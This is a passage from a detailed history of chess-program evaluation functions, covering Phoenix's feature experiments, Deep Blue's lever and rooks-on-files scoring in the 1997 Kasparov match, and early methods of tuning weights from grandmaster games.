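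Each match had 20 games, from ten starting positions that each side played once as White and once as Black. The positions came from ten moves into the game, so that opening knowledge would not affect the result. Every version searched exactly five plies. When a game reached an endgame, another program, Cray Blitz, evaluated the position and scored it between 0 and 1, with a full point for an advantage of one pawn. Schaeffer and Marsland needed an outside evaluation because the two versions used different criteria, and sometimes each scored its own side as winning. The experiments took 1,120 games and more than six months of computing.

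The version with tactics alone was rated 1110, and match results put the complete program at 1786, an improvement of 676 points. The complete program's tournament rating was 1840. The routine for space and mobility contributed almost half of the gain. It was also the simplest to write and, according to Schaeffer and Marsland, required no real expert knowledge. They cite Slater's 1950 paper, which had already argued that mobility was important.

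After that, each addition improved the program's play less. The three smallest gains came from incremental scores, the planner and pawn structure. These were the three largest routines, contained the most rules and had probably taken the most work to write.

Some additions seemed to do harm. With tactics, space and mobility, and centre control in place, the version with king safety added won its match by 10.65 to 9.35, but the version with pawn structure added lost by 8.85 to 11.15. By the Elo formula, these scores correspond to a gain of about 23 points and a loss of about 40. Phoenix also often played better without its pawn structure routine in the removal experiment. Schaeffer and Marsland suggest that the routine might contain a bug or represent the ideas badly, or that the rest of the program might lack the knowledge needed to use it. Their results don't show which explanation is correct.

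The value of a routine also depended on which others were present. The space and mobility routine was the best first addition to a bare program, but the pawn weaknesses routine was the most valuable one to keep in a complete program. The planner looked almost useless while the program was being built up, and only removing it from the full version showed its benefit. A programmer who tests one idea at a time and keeps whatever helps may therefore reject a good feature by trying it too early, or keep a feature that a later one has made redundant.

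A weighted sum does not easily capture interactions between features, because each feature adds its points regardless of the others. A programmer might give 30 points for a weak enemy pawn and 20 for a mobile rook, but the two together are worth more than 50 if the rook's mobility allows an attack on the pawn. If two features detect nearly the same advantage, the sum counts it twice.

The individual match results are less reliable than the overall pattern. If the result of one game typically varies by 0.4 of a point around its average, the total over 20 games varies by about 1.8 points. The king safety match was 0.65 points from an even score and the pawn structure match 1.15, so luck could explain either result. The evidence against pawn structure is stronger than its match score suggests, because the same finding appeared in both experiments. The effect of space and mobility is too large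 to attribute to luck. Schaeffer and Marsland warn of statistical variation and point out that another programmer's version of the same ideas might do better or worse.

### What a richer evaluation costs

The five-ply limit made the comparison cleaner, but it also let a version with a slow, elaborate evaluation take longer over its move without searching less deeply. Under a tournament clock, a program that spends more time on each position examines fewer of them.

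A rough calculation gives an idea of the price. In the best case, alpha-beta examines about 30^(d/2) positions to search d plies, so each extra ply multiplies the work by √30, or about 5.5. In 1978 Chess 4.7 examined 3,600 positions a second. With 100 seconds for a move, that makes 360,000 positions, enough for about 7.5 plies. Schaeffer and Marsland quote a finding by Ken Thompson that an extra ply is worth about 250 rating points. If a programmer adds features that make the program take longer over each position, the cost is as follows:

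| Time per position | Positions in 100 seconds | Depth in plies | Rating points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 360,000 | 7.52 | 0 |
| 10 per cent longer | 327,000 | 7.47 | 14 |
| Twice as long | 180,000 | 7.12 | 100 |
| 5.5 times as long | 65,000 | 6.52 | 250 |

A set of features that doubles the time per position must therefore add more than 100 points at equal depth to make the program stronger. On these figures, the 23 points that king safety gained in Phoenix would disappear if the routine slowed the program by about 17 per cent. All the added routines together gained 676 points, equivalent to 2.7 plies, so they would strengthen the program unless they made it a hundred times slower. Some knowledge was clearly worth the time it took, but the refinements were doubtful because they were large routines that gained little and took time in every position.

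This helps to explain why a programmer might correctly implement a grandmaster's good explanation and still leave it out of the program. It also favoured features that a program could compute quickly, such as the number of moves a piece can make, over those that required careful analysis of the whole board.

Marsland and Björnsson noted that each additional ply adds less than the one before, so the figure of 250 points does not hold at every depth. If a ply adds only 100 points, doubling the time per position loses about 40, and a richer evaluation becomes easier to justify. They therefore expected programmers to put less effort into search and more into knowledge, which they thought the field had neglected. They also described acquiring that knowledge as "long and tedious" and hoped for tools that would extract it automatically from large databases.

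The calculation also treats knowledge and depth as interchangeable, but searching an eighth ply rarely makes up for a missing king safety term when a weak king leads to a loss only twenty moves later.

Around 1980 most of the results favoured speed. In December 1978 Chess 4.7 lost to Belle, a chess machine that Thompson and Joe Condon had built at Bell Laboratories. Belle examined about 5,000 positions a second. By the arithmetic above, its speed advantage over Chess 4.7 was worth only a fifth of a ply, or about 50 points, so one game proves little. At the 1980 world championship Belle tied with Chaos, one of the few remaining selective programs, and won the play-off convincingly. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, calls this perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge. But it was again a single game, and Belle had special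 hardware, so the result is better evidence about fast machines than about what a programmer should do on an ordinary computer.

Speed alone had limits too. In the 1980s, graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University built ChipTest around a chip that one of them, Feng-hsiung Hsu, had designed. Murray Campbell, a fellow member of the group, recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006) that ChipTest searched very strongly but had a very simple evaluation function. The group wrote a fuller one for its next machine, Deep Thought, which beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament. IBM hired the team to build Deep Thought's successor, Deep Blue, which largely avoided the trade-off between knowledge and speed because its chips evaluated positions in hardware.

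## Deep Blue and the rook on a file that might open

Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue, in February 1996, by four points to two. The IBM team knew it could make the machine faster for the rematch, so it concentrated on teaching Deep Blue more chess. Joel Benjamin joined full-time in August 1996, played the machine in many positions, and filled notebooks with its mistakes. Hsu, who designed the chips, says in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005) that Benjamin played "take-back chess", retracting his own moves and trying others until he found the bad move. Joe Hoane then had to turn the notes into something the machine could compute. In *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters*, Hoane calls this "a problem of articulation".

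Benjamin observed that whenever Deep Blue could open a file for a rook by exchanging pawns, it made the exchange too early. He said that "the rook was already well placed" and that the machine should award points for it before the file opened.

Suppose a program gives a rook 40 points on an open file and nothing behind its own pawn. It adds the 40 points if the pawns on that file are exchanged before the end of its search, and none if they stay. The scoring therefore rewards exchanging the pawns early, even if the exchange would be worth far more twenty moves later.

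Unlike the player Meyer-Kahlen had asked, Benjamin could identify the mistake, its cause and a remedy. Hsu remembers Hoane fetching him to see the demonstration. Hsu says even a beginner's book advises putting a rook on an open file and doubling rooks there if possible. But the opponent can usually do the same, and once the rooks are traded, control of the file no longer matters. It can be better to keep the file closed, line up pieces behind the pawn, and open the file at the best moment. The team built a bonus for having that option into the hardware.

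Benjamin joined just in time for this, when the design of the 1997 chip was in its later stages. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes that chip as a major revision of the one that played in 1996. The 1997 chip evaluated positions in fixed circuits, so Hsu had to design the test for a feature into it before manufacture. The team could still change the feature's weight afterwards in software, and Hsu says they built it that way because they didn't know the right weights.

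### One feature, several descriptions

Hsu's memoir, *Behind Deep Blue*, calls the feature a "potentially open file". In Klein's summary, Deep Blue scored rooks higher on files that captures could later open, and this led it to place its rooks ideally in one position.

The team's 2002 technical description of the machine instead calls some pawns "semi-transparent" to rooks. A pawn is semi-transparent if, for example, it is a lever. A rook behind such a pawn gets about half the value it would get on an unblocked file.

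The two names almost certainly refer to the same feature. Hsu co-wrote the technical description, and both there and in his interview he describes a feature of the 1997 hardware that rewards a rook before its file opens and that mattered in the second game of the match. In the interview he also credits Benjamin with the idea, which connects the feature to Benjamin's remark about early exchanges. But the technical description doesn't mention that remark, and none of these accounts explicitly equates the two names.

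Hsu's description and the published test also differ slightly in content. Hsu said that, ideally, a player has the option of opening the file and the opponent doesn't. The published test for a lever can't detect this, because pawns capture diagonally and any two pawns in a lever attack each other. If White's pawn on a4 can take a pawn on b5, Black's pawn can also take on a4. White's advantage has to come from where the rooks stand and which file each capture would open.

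### The rooks-on-files table

The rule for levers modified a larger scheme for scoring rooks. The chip went through the board one file at a time and looked up two values for each file, one for White's rooks and one for Black's, which makes sixteen lookups per position. Five facts about the file determined which entry it used:

| Field | Number of values | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Unopposed | 2 | 0 if there is an enemy pawn on the file, 1 if there is none |
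| Blockage | 4 | What stands in the way of an invasion along the file |
| Semi-open | 2 | 0 if the side has a pawn of its own on the file, 1 if it has none |
| Rook count | 3 | How many of the side's rooks are on the file and not behind its own pawns: 0, 1 or 2 |
| Centrality | 4 | 0 for the a- and h-files, 1 for b and g, 2 for c and f, 3 for d and e |

Every combination had its own entry, so each side's table had 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 entries. The five fields took up eight bits, enough for 256 combinations. A quarter of these were never valid because the two-bit rook count had only three legal values.

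The blockage field's meaning depended on whether there was an enemy pawn on the file. A minor piece is a knight or a bishop.

| Blockage | No enemy pawn on the file | Enemy pawn on the file |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The rook can safely reach the seventh or eighth rank | The pawn has no protection |
| 1 | A minor piece guarded by a pawn blocks the file | A minor piece guarded by a pawn shields the enemy pawn |
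| 2 | Enemy minor pieces guard the seventh and eighth ranks | A minor piece protects the pawn |
| 3 | Other enemy pieces guard the seventh and eighth ranks | Another pawn protects the pawn, a case the team called "granite" |

Shannon had listed "rook on an open file" as a single feature. Hsu recalls that the usual term for open files did badly when the team compared it with grandmasters' moves. They concluded that it mattered both who controlled the file and where the rook could break in. The blockage field records the second factor. It gave separate entries to a rook on an open file with a safe route to the seventh rank and a rook facing a well-defended bishop, so the team could value them differently.

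Six of each entry's ten bits held the base value, which went straight into the evaluation. The other four held two codes of two bits each, and each code stood for a multiplier of 2, 1.5, 1 or 0.5. The chip used one code when the kings had castled on the same side and the other when they had castled on opposite sides.

The multipliers applied only to files next to the enemy king. The chip multiplied the base value by the relevant multiplier and added the result to its king safety score. With a hypothetical base value of 20 and a multiplier of 1.5, a rook on such a file would earn 20 points for its placement and add 30 to king safety. As a special case, the a-file counted as next to the c-file, and the h-file as next to the f-file.

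The chip then scaled the king safety part by how much material remained. With most pieces on the board it might keep its full value, but in an endgame it shrank almost to zero. This encouraged Deep Blue to exchange pieces when its own king was less safe than its opponent's. A rook on the same file could therefore have very different values at different stages of a game, which a fixed weight for open files could not provide.

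### Before and after a lever

In the second game of the 1997 match, for example, Deep Blue was playing White and had a rook on a1 behind a pawn on a2. Black had a rook on a8 and pawns on a6 and b5. On its 19th move, Deep Blue pushed its a-pawn to a4, where it could capture the pawn on b5.

The team published the layout of the table but not the numbers in it, so the point values here are invented. The example also assumes that the chip calculated the value of the "unblocked" file by ignoring White's own pawn, and then halved that value.

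| | Before the pawn moves to a4 | After, ignoring White's a-pawn |
|---|---|---|
| Unopposed | 0 (Black has a pawn on a6) | 0 |
| Blockage | 0 (no pawn or minor piece protects a6) | 0 |
| Semi-open | 0 | 1 |
| Rook count | 0 | 1 |
| Centrality | 0 | 0 |
| Base value | 0 | 24 |
| Points awarded | 0 | 12 (half of 24) |

The rook has not moved and the file is still closed, but White now has 12 points for having the rook there. None of these points count toward king safety, because Black's king is on g8, far from the a-file.

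Suppose White also brings the other rook to the a-file. The entry for two rooks might be worth 36, so White gets half of that, 18. Black's rook on a8 gets nothing, because the pawn in front of it on a6 has nothing to capture. If White takes on b5 and Black recaptures with the a-pawn, the file is completely open. White's two rooks might then be worth 40 and Black's single rook 28.

| White's score for the a-file minus Black's | Pawns still in place | After the exchange |
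|---|---|---|
| No credit behind a lever | 0 | +12 |
| Half credit behind a lever | +18 | +12 |

Without the half credit, the program gains 12 points by exchanging at once, which is the mistake Benjamin saw. With the half credit, exchanging lowers its score by 6 points, so the program waits. But if Black's rook leaves the a-file, the exchange takes White from +18 to +40, and the program opens the file immediately. This is close to Hsu's description of opening the file at the best moment, although the program only compares two sums.

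The result depends on the invented numbers. If White's two rooks were worth 60 on the open file, the exchange would give +32 and the program would still exchange too early. The published test also checks only whether a capture is possible, so a rook could get half credit behind a pawn whose capture would be a blunder.

### The a-file in game 2

Kasparov, playing Black, chose a quiet line of the Spanish Opening that tends to produce locked pawns. Programs usually handled such positions badly, and *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) describes this choice as part of his strategy for beating the machine. But Benjamin had spent a lot of time making Deep Blue play closed positions.

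The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* lists the moves. Deep Blue took its first 17 moves from an opening library and a database of grandmaster games, without searching. Even 19.a4, the pawn move that created the lever, got a bonus of nine centipawns from the database. The game left the database after Kasparov's reply, so Deep Blue's later moves got no such bonuses.

On move 23 Deep Blue played its rook from e1 to c1, and Kasparov pushed a pawn from c5 to c4. This locked the pawns on that side of the board, so the only pawn capture that could still open the a-file for White was a4 takes b5. Deep Blue left those pawns in place and moved one rook to a3 and the other to a1, behind the pawn on a4. These two moves gained almost nothing by Shannon's count of mobility, since the rooks had seven legal moves between them before and eight afterwards.

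The chess column in The Independent noted that human players know the plan of doubling rooks on the a-file before capturing on b5, and concluded that Deep Blue had worked it out "from first principles". That is doubtful, because the team had deliberately programmed the machine to favour rooks behind a pawn lever.

On move 26 Deep Blue pushed its f-pawn to f4, creating a second lever, this time against Black's pawn on e5. It captured that pawn on the next move, and Black recaptured with the d-pawn. The exchange gave White a passed pawn on d5, which no enemy pawn could stop, and half-opened the f-file, where Deep Blue placed its queen.

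Deep Blue still kept the a-file closed. If Kasparov had captured on a4, Deep Blue could have recaptured and attacked the isolated pawn on a6 along a half-open file. Kasparov's pieces stayed mostly on his back two ranks, and he had to be ready for the file to open at any time. Hsu thinks this long defence drained Kasparov psychologically.

Deep Blue took on b5 on move 36, 17 moves after it had created the lever. Kasparov recaptured with the a-pawn, one pair of rooks came off, and White's queen and remaining rook controlled the a-file. The queen reached a7 on move 39 and the rook gave check on a8 on move 41. Kasparov resigned after Deep Blue played its rook to a6 on move 45.

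The team considered the credit for levers critically important in this game. Benjamin (2007), in the magazine column *Wolff Morrow*, thinks that commercial programs of the day would not have played several of the moves, especially the build-up on the a-file. The moves fit the feature, but none of these accounts reports switching it off and having Deep Blue search the same positions again, which would have tested its effect directly. The feature also can't explain why Deep Blue finally captured on move 36, since half credit for a lever is a reason to keep the lever. Other features, or lines found by the search, must have outweighed that credit.

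### Kasparov's suspicion

The dispute was about what Deep Blue did when it opened the file. On move 36 it could have played its queen to b6, attacking a bishop and threatening to win pawns, and most observers expected a computer to do so. Deep Blue instead captured on b5, and on move 37 it moved its bishop to e4.

*Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015) reproduces grandmaster John Nunn's explanation. If White moved the queen to b6 and then took two pawns, Black could push the e-pawn from e5 to e4 and bring the queen to e5, with real counterplay. A white bishop on e4 stops the pawn from advancing and leaves Black with almost nothing to do. Nunn asked whether Deep Blue had rejected the pawns through very deep analysis or through "some subtle programming".

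The third possibility was human intervention, which Kasparov raised after game 3. He believed that only the best players could find the bishop move. Yet at the end of the same game, the machine missed that its last move allowed an "easy" draw by perpetual check, an endless series of checks that the king can't escape. Kasparov missed it too, and resigned.

Schaeffer and Plaat give a programmer's explanation. Deep Blue first ranked the queen move highest, but a deeper search lowered its score because Black got compensation for the lost material. The search reached this compensation but not the perpetual check, which lay a few plies deeper. A player who can see a subtle positional point would normally also see a draw by repeated checks, so Kasparov found it suspicious that Deep Blue found one and missed the other, but this is common for a program with a limited search.

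The time Deep Blue took also caused suspicion. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich, in *A new era*, write from Kasparov's side that the machine had been taking three or four minutes a move but spent fifteen on its 35th, an exchange of pieces. Schaeffer and Plaat report a pause of about fifteen minutes before the bishop move two moves later. Mader (2006), in *Game 2, IBM Kasparov vs. Deep Blue, move 36.axb5*, reads the machine's logs as showing almost seven minutes for the capture on move 36. These accounts can't all refer to the same pause, but a long pause has an ordinary explanation. Deep Blue was programmed to search past its normal time if the score of its best move fell by 15 points or more, or looked likely to fall.

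Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich also thought the machine's style had changed too much since the first game, when it had played like an ordinary materialistic computer. They suspected the team had altered its evaluation overnight. In a comment under Silver's article, Benjamin confirmed the team made some changes between games, which the rules allowed, but said he didn't think they had changed the piece values. He added that in the logs, every move was the one the machine itself ranked highest just before playing it.

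IBM published those logs only years after the match, and they were its own records, so they could not convince anyone who already distrusted the company. Other programs provide more independent evidence. Klein ran Rebel 8, an engine released in 1996, on a modern computer, and after a few hours it rated the bishop move best. A home computer of 1997 might not have found the move during a game, but the test shows that a program with an evaluation function from that period could find it without a grandmaster's help. This removes the main reason for the suspicion that Kasparov later withdrew.

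### Comparisons with Fritz

Friedel compared Deep Blue's moves throughout the match with those of Fritz. According to *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters*, Fritz found 80 per cent of them within about a minute, and most of the rest after six or eight hours. It never found a handful, perhaps 1 per cent, even when Friedel and Kasparov gave it substantial clues. Friedel concluded that Deep Blue's advantage came from its programming, not its speed of 200 million positions a second.

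The figures support this only weakly. Deep Blue made 260 moves in the six games, so 1 per cent is two or three moves. Friedel estimated that Fritz was a thousand times less powerful than Deep Blue. If that refers to speed, Fritz would have needed about 50 hours to examine as many positions as Deep Blue did in three minutes. In eight hours it would have done less than a fifth of that work, so Deep Blue's greater speed could still explain some of the remaining moves.

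Mader made a better-controlled comparison for the capture on move 36. At 130 million positions a second, Deep Blue would have examined about 55 billion in its seven minutes. Mader ran Fritz 9 for 21 hours, in which it examined 75 billion positions, and Deep Shredder 9 for 47 hours, in which it examined 66 billion. Both still ranked the queen move to b6 first. This suggests that the programs differed from Deep Blue because of how they searched and evaluated, not how many positions they examined. But Shredder's score for the queen move had fallen from 1.39 pawns to 0.52, and the capture was its second choice, so a longer search might have ranked the capture first.

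In 2007 Wolff Morrow, the reader in Benjamin's column, analysed the whole game with Fritz 10. Fritz's choices differed from Deep Blue's on only three moves: the pawn push to f4 on move 26, the capture on b5 on move 36, and the final rook move that allowed the draw. All the programs Morrow tried found the disputed bishop move instantly.

Excluding the 17 opening moves, Fritz 10 agreed on 25 of 28 moves, or 89 per cent. In 1997, Fritz had already matched 80 per cent of the moves across the whole match within a minute, so much of this agreement probably comes from moves that any good program would play. Fritz 10's choice of both rook moves to the a-file is more informative. If Benjamin is right that commercial programs would not have built up there in 1997, they could do so within ten years. He believes their programmers had learned from Deep Blue, but Morrow's comparison can't show how they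 did it.

A disagreement with Fritz also doesn't show that Deep Blue was wrong. Silver found that three leading engines of 2015, Houdini 4, Stockfish 6 and Komodo 8, all chose the capture on move 36. In Komodo's analysis, the queen move kept a similar advantage if White followed it with the bishop move to e4 and didn't grab pawns, so the choice that had caused so much suspicion mattered less than either side had thought.

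### How high to set a lever

Morrow guessed that Deep Blue had pushed its f-pawn on move 26 because its programmers had assigned a high value to such moves. Benjamin agreed and wrote that the move came from his work on levers in closed positions: "We may have set the value for levers unusually high". They had wanted to make sure Deep Blue would play them.

This value can't have come only from the half credit for rooks. When Deep Blue pushed the pawn, both its rooks were on the a-file, so the rooks-on-files table gave it no credit for a lever on the f-file. The search might have found lines in which a rook came to f1, but Benjamin's words suggest a more general reward for levers. The published list of features doesn't include such a reward, but its table for aspects of pawn structure "not handled elsewhere" might have contained one.

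According to Benjamin's account, when the team wanted Deep Blue to play a certain kind of move, they raised the relevant weight until they were confident that it would. How high the weight had to be depended on everything else in the evaluation, so a bonus of 30 centipawns for a lever would not necessarily mean that a lever was worth three tenths of a pawn.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lever on the f-file is worth 10 points in a typical closed position. Pushing the pawn also exposes White's king slightly, and the program subtracts 25 points for that. With a lever weight of 10, the move scores −15 and the program rejects it. With a weight of 30, it scores +5 and the program may play it. If the penalty of 25 is correct, the higher weight makes the program play bad moves. But if the penalty is too large for closed positions, where the opponent can't easily attack the king, the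 inflated lever weight offsets the error, and the program makes the right move even though both numbers are wrong. If somebody later corrected only the penalty, the inflated weight would make the program push pawns when it shouldn't.

The team was also preparing for Kasparov, who was likely to aim for closed positions. A machine that kept them closed might move its pieces back and forth while he slowly improved his own. Overvaluing levers could weaken its play slightly in many positions but protect it from that much larger danger. A weight that is too high for general use can therefore be sensible for a six-game match against one player.

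Fritz 10's preference for another move is consistent with Benjamin's suspicion that the weight was too high, but doesn't confirm it. Morrow recalled that grandmaster Yasser Seirawan had called the pawn push "Simply superb". Only test games with different weights could have settled the question, and the best value would have been best only for Deep Blue, given its other weights and search depth. A programmer who copied the number would also have copied its adjustments for Deep Blue's other errors.

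## Setting the values of Deep Blue's 8,000 features

Deep Blue and Kasparov were tied 2–2 after four games of their 1996 match, and Kasparov won the last two. Hsu (1999) says he won them easily because he had pinpointed the machine's weaknesses, and attributes much of the trouble to gaps in its chess knowledge. For the 1997 rematch, the programmers could have made the machine two to four times faster with more work on the software, but they spent that time on chess knowledge.

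The redesigned chip could recognise more than 8,000 features, up from about 6,400. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu say in *Deep Blue* (2001) that a number of the new features dealt with specific problems from the 1996 match and from test games against Benjamin. Benjamin had got his job partly by winning both his games against a smaller, 24-chip version of the machine during preparations for the 1996 match.

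The final chips for the 1996 match arrived only three weeks before it began. The team wasn't sure how to use some of the features, so it gave them a weight of zero, which meant they had no effect. Campbell told the Computer History Museum that the initial weights for the others came "off the top of our head", based on experience with Deep Thought. The team spent most of the time between the 1996 and 1997 matches designing, testing and correcting the evaluation function.

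### Tracing a bad move to its cause

Every day Benjamin sent the team notes about moves he found suspicious, many of which Deep Blue had considered but not played. As it searched, the computer printed the line of play it expected, and an odd move might appear there briefly and then disappear as the search went deeper. Campbell treated even these moves as a sign that something was wrong.

The team then had to decide whether the search, the evaluation or Benjamin was at fault. Suppose Deep Blue chooses to trade a bishop for a knight, and Benjamin thinks it should keep the bishop. If the trade loses a pawn 14 plies later and the machine searched only 12 plies ahead, the search was too shallow. If the trade loses nothing concrete, the evaluation may score the bishop too low, or it may score something else in the resulting position too high. If every other move loses a piece, Benjamin is wrong.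 Campbell remembered many cases like the last one, in which the team assumed it had found a bug but learned after a long investigation that Deep Blue had no better move.

In February 1997 the team also discovered a bug that made Deep Blue register a queen that wasn't on the board. *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* traces the error to a newly designed chip and reports that the team needed two weeks to correct for it in software.

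Campbell found that a program with a deep search usually plays reasonably even if its code contains terrible mistakes, because it still wins material when it can. This makes the program robust, but it also gives the programmer fewer clues to errors in the evaluation, so a feature with a badly wrong weight may go unnoticed for many games.

Correcting one weight could also make Deep Blue play worse in other positions. The team kept a large set of test positions, some tactical and some positional, and reran it periodically to check that the machine still solved the ones it should. But a correct move didn't prove that the weights were right, because the search might have found it even with bad weights. Campbell called the process "very slow, very painful" and said it took the vast majority of his time.

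The direct way to test a weight is to play the old value against the new one, but this would have taken too long. Detecting a gain of 10 Elo points takes roughly 3,000 games. At three minutes a move, a game of 40 moves a side lasts four hours, so two full-sized machines would have needed about 500 days to test one change, longer than the interval between the two matches. Pairs of single chips could have played many games at once, but the new chips were not ready until early 1997, and a weight that suits one chip may not suit 480 chips that together search a few plies deeper.

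The team learned little from games against other programs. Campbell said that the commercial programs of the time were "trivial opponents" on the team's personal computers, and that the team brought in grandmasters for this reason. The grandmasters were better opponents but struggled to put their intuition into terms the team could program.

### Features the chip could not add

Deep Blue's chip tested for all its features in parallel, so the team added features between 1996 and 1997 without slowing the evaluation, whereas extra routines would have slowed it in a program like Phoenix.

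The choice of weights could have a small effect on Deep Blue's speed. The chip first made a fast evaluation, which took one clock cycle and covered the largest terms, such as material and the placement of the pieces. A slow evaluation then took 11 cycles to scan the board file by file for king safety, pawn structure and similar features. The chip skipped the slow evaluation if the fast score was already so high or low that the slow part was unlikely to matter. According to Hsu, only about 15 per cent of positions needed the slow evaluation at realistic depths. Very large weights in the slow evaluation would have made it riskier to skip, and skipping it less often would have slowed the chip.

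If Benjamin noticed something the finished chip had no test for, the team had to leave it out of the evaluation or approximate it with features the chip already had. For example, a chip might be unable to detect a bishop shut in by its own pawns but able to count the pawns on squares of the bishop's colour. A larger penalty for those pawns would correct the score for many bad bishops, but it would also penalise an active bishop standing in front of the same pawns.

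The team had tried another solution in Deep Thought 2, the machine it built at IBM before Deep Blue. Its evaluation hardware couldn't recognise endings with bishops of opposite colours, in which each side has one bishop, one on light squares and the other on dark. Neither bishop can attack a square that the other controls, so the weaker side can often block the enemy pawns for good, and an extra pawn or even two may not be enough to win. A program that only counts material won't avoid such an ending.

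The team wrote a software patch to correct this and similar errors, but it slowed the machine down and caused strange results where the software part of the search handed over to the hardware. Suppose Deep Thought 2 is two pawns ahead, at +200, and can trade into an ending with opposite-coloured bishops that is really worth +40. If the patch corrects the score only in the software's part of the search, a trade early in the line scores +40, while the same trade a few moves later falls in the hardware's part and still scores +200. The program will then choose lines that delay the trade, although the delay gains nothing. The team kept the patch anyway because the missing features were too important to leave out.

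Hsu gave the later chip a better way to correct omissions. The team could connect a reprogrammable circuit to the chip to recognise new features, but they ran out of time and never used such a circuit in Deep Blue.

### Weights that changed with the position

Deep Blue's weights changed during a game. Before each search, a program called the evaluation function generator calculated values for the features based on the position on the board. Static values stayed the same throughout the search, while the chip scaled dynamic values up or down in each position it evaluated, according to which pieces were left. The dynamic values included king safety, penalties for weak pawns and bonuses for passed pawns.

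Dynamic values mattered because Deep Blue searched about 12 plies ahead in ordinary lines and up to about 40 in forcing ones, so a search that began in the middlegame could easily reach an endgame. The penalty for an isolated pawn might be 20 points with all the pieces on the board but 35 after most of them have gone, because the enemy king can then approach and attack the pawn. With a static penalty of 20, the machine would underestimate this weakness in the endgame and might trade pieces into a bad ending.

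The generator also saved the team from choosing 8,000 numbers one by one, because it used formulas to calculate related weights from a much smaller set of base values. To use invented numbers, the formula for the rooks-on-files table might give 20 points to one rook with a clear path along an edge file and add 3 points for each file closer to the centre. It might then increase the total by half for a second rook, and halve it if a well-defended bishop blocks the way.

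| | One rook, clear path | Two rooks, clear path | One rook, blocked | Two rooks, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a- or h-file | 20 | 30 | 10 | 15 |
| b- or g-file | 23 | 34.5 | 11.5 | 17.25 |
| c- or f-file | 26 | 39 | 13 | 19.5 |
| d- or e-file | 29 | 43.5 | 14.5 | 21.75 |

Here four decisions set 16 entries. If Benjamin complained that the machine undervalued rooks, changing the 20 to 24 would raise all of them. But any entry that should be an exception gets the wrong value until somebody notices. For instance, two rooks facing a well-defended bishop might be worth no more than one.

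Deep Thought had worked in much the same way. Its hardware held nearly 40,000 adjustable numbers, but the programmers derived them all from about 100 parameters. The Deep Blue team therefore had to make fewer than 8,000 separate judgements, though still too many to test individually.

### Learning weights from grandmaster games

In the late 1980s, Andreas Nowatzyk, a member of the Deep Thought group at Carnegie Mellon, wrote a program to set those 100 or so parameters automatically. Deep Thought's score for a position P, written E(P), was a weighted sum like Shannon's. If somebody could supply the correct score O(P) for a large number of positions, the standard method of least squares would find the weights that make the total squared error as small as possible:

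error = Σ (O(P) − E(P))²

Nobody could supply those scores, so the group used 868 grandmaster games and assumed that the winner's moves were good. If a grandmaster had 20 legal moves and chose one, the position after that move should score higher than the positions after the other 19. The tuner ignored the loser's moves and the first few moves of each game.

For each legal move, Deep Thought searched three plies and then followed captures until the position was quiet. The tuner kept a record of the features in the final position of the best line, so it could calculate how any change in the weights would change the score. It then worked in rounds:

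1. It took the current score of each move as a starting point.
2. It set a slightly higher target for the grandmaster's move and slightly lower targets for the others. With 19 alternatives, it might add 19 points to the grandmaster's move and subtract 1 from each of the rest, so that scores as a whole did not drift upwards.
3. It found the weights that came closest to all these targets across the whole set of games.
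4. It repeated the process with the new weights.

This made Deep Thought agree with the grandmasters more often, but at first didn't make it play better. Gomboc, Buro and Marsland report in *Tuning evaluation functions by maximizing concordance* that the group concluded the two goals were "not really the same thing".

One likely reason is that grandmasters often choose moves for tactical reasons that a three-ply search is too shallow to detect. If a grandmaster moves a rook back to avoid a fork five plies later, the tuner treats the move as a preference for a less active rook and lowers the weight for active rooks. The group tried to limit this by excluding any move that changed the score by more than half a pawn, since such a large change probably involved tactics. Searching more deeply during tuning also produced better weights, but the group's computers were too slow to go far beyond three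 plies, whereas Deep Thought searched nine or more in real games.

Nowatzyk then made the size of the correction depend on how badly Deep Thought had misjudged a move. The program matched more grandmaster moves and played slightly better, but the scores of good and bad moves also moved closer together. Its play became more erratic, presumably because small errors could now change which move scored highest. Nowatzyk added a further correction to keep the scores spread out.

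The best weights usually appeared after 10 to 15 rounds, although agreement with the grandmasters kept rising for 20 to 30. Gomboc and his co-authors describe a similar result from Marsland's own experiments. Tuning worked well when it aimed to place the recommended move fairly high on the program's list, but made things worse when it tried to force that move into first place. A grandmaster's move is often only one of several good ones, so a program that learns to reject all the alternatives learns to reject some good moves.

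Some features also occurred too rarely in 868 games for the tuner to set their weights reliably. But when the group used it to adjust whole tables of values, it produced a few patterns that nobody had programmed. For example, the bonus for advancing a pawn rose more steeply near the centre of the board and levelled off towards the promotion squares. Campbell recognised some of these patterns as known chess principles, though play improved only slightly.

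Schaeffer and a colleague, Paul Lu, tried the method on their draughts program Chinook in 1990 but never found weights as good as the ones they had set by hand, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Automated Tuning*. For Deep Blue, the IBM team experimented again with making the evaluation predict grandmaster moves. The experiments gave some guidance, but Deep Blue had far more weights to adjust than Deep Thought, and people still set most of them.

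### Tuning a few weights at a time

Automatic methods did better on narrower problems. One program used hill-climbing to look for features in the 1996 evaluation function whose weights were unreliable. It started with a guess for a weight, changed it slightly, kept the change if the results improved, and stopped when no small change helped. If a feature has one best weight, the program should end up near it wherever it starts. For some features, it settled on different values depending on where it started.

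A single weight can fail when a feature covers situations that are too different. Having two bishops might be worth 50 points in an open position but only 10 behind locked pawns, and a programmer could adjust the weight forever without finding a value that is right for both. Splitting the feature into two cases works better, and the Deep Blue team added circuits to the 1997 chip that made finer distinctions of this kind.

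The other method came from backgammon. In *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, Gerald Tesauro of IBM argued that experts naturally choose between moves rather than score them. Asking a backgammon player to give each move a number would be slow and would produce poor data. Recording the move he played is much easier. Tesauro therefore trained a neural network by showing it two positions at a time, one from the expert's move and one from an alternative, and teaching it to pick the expert's.

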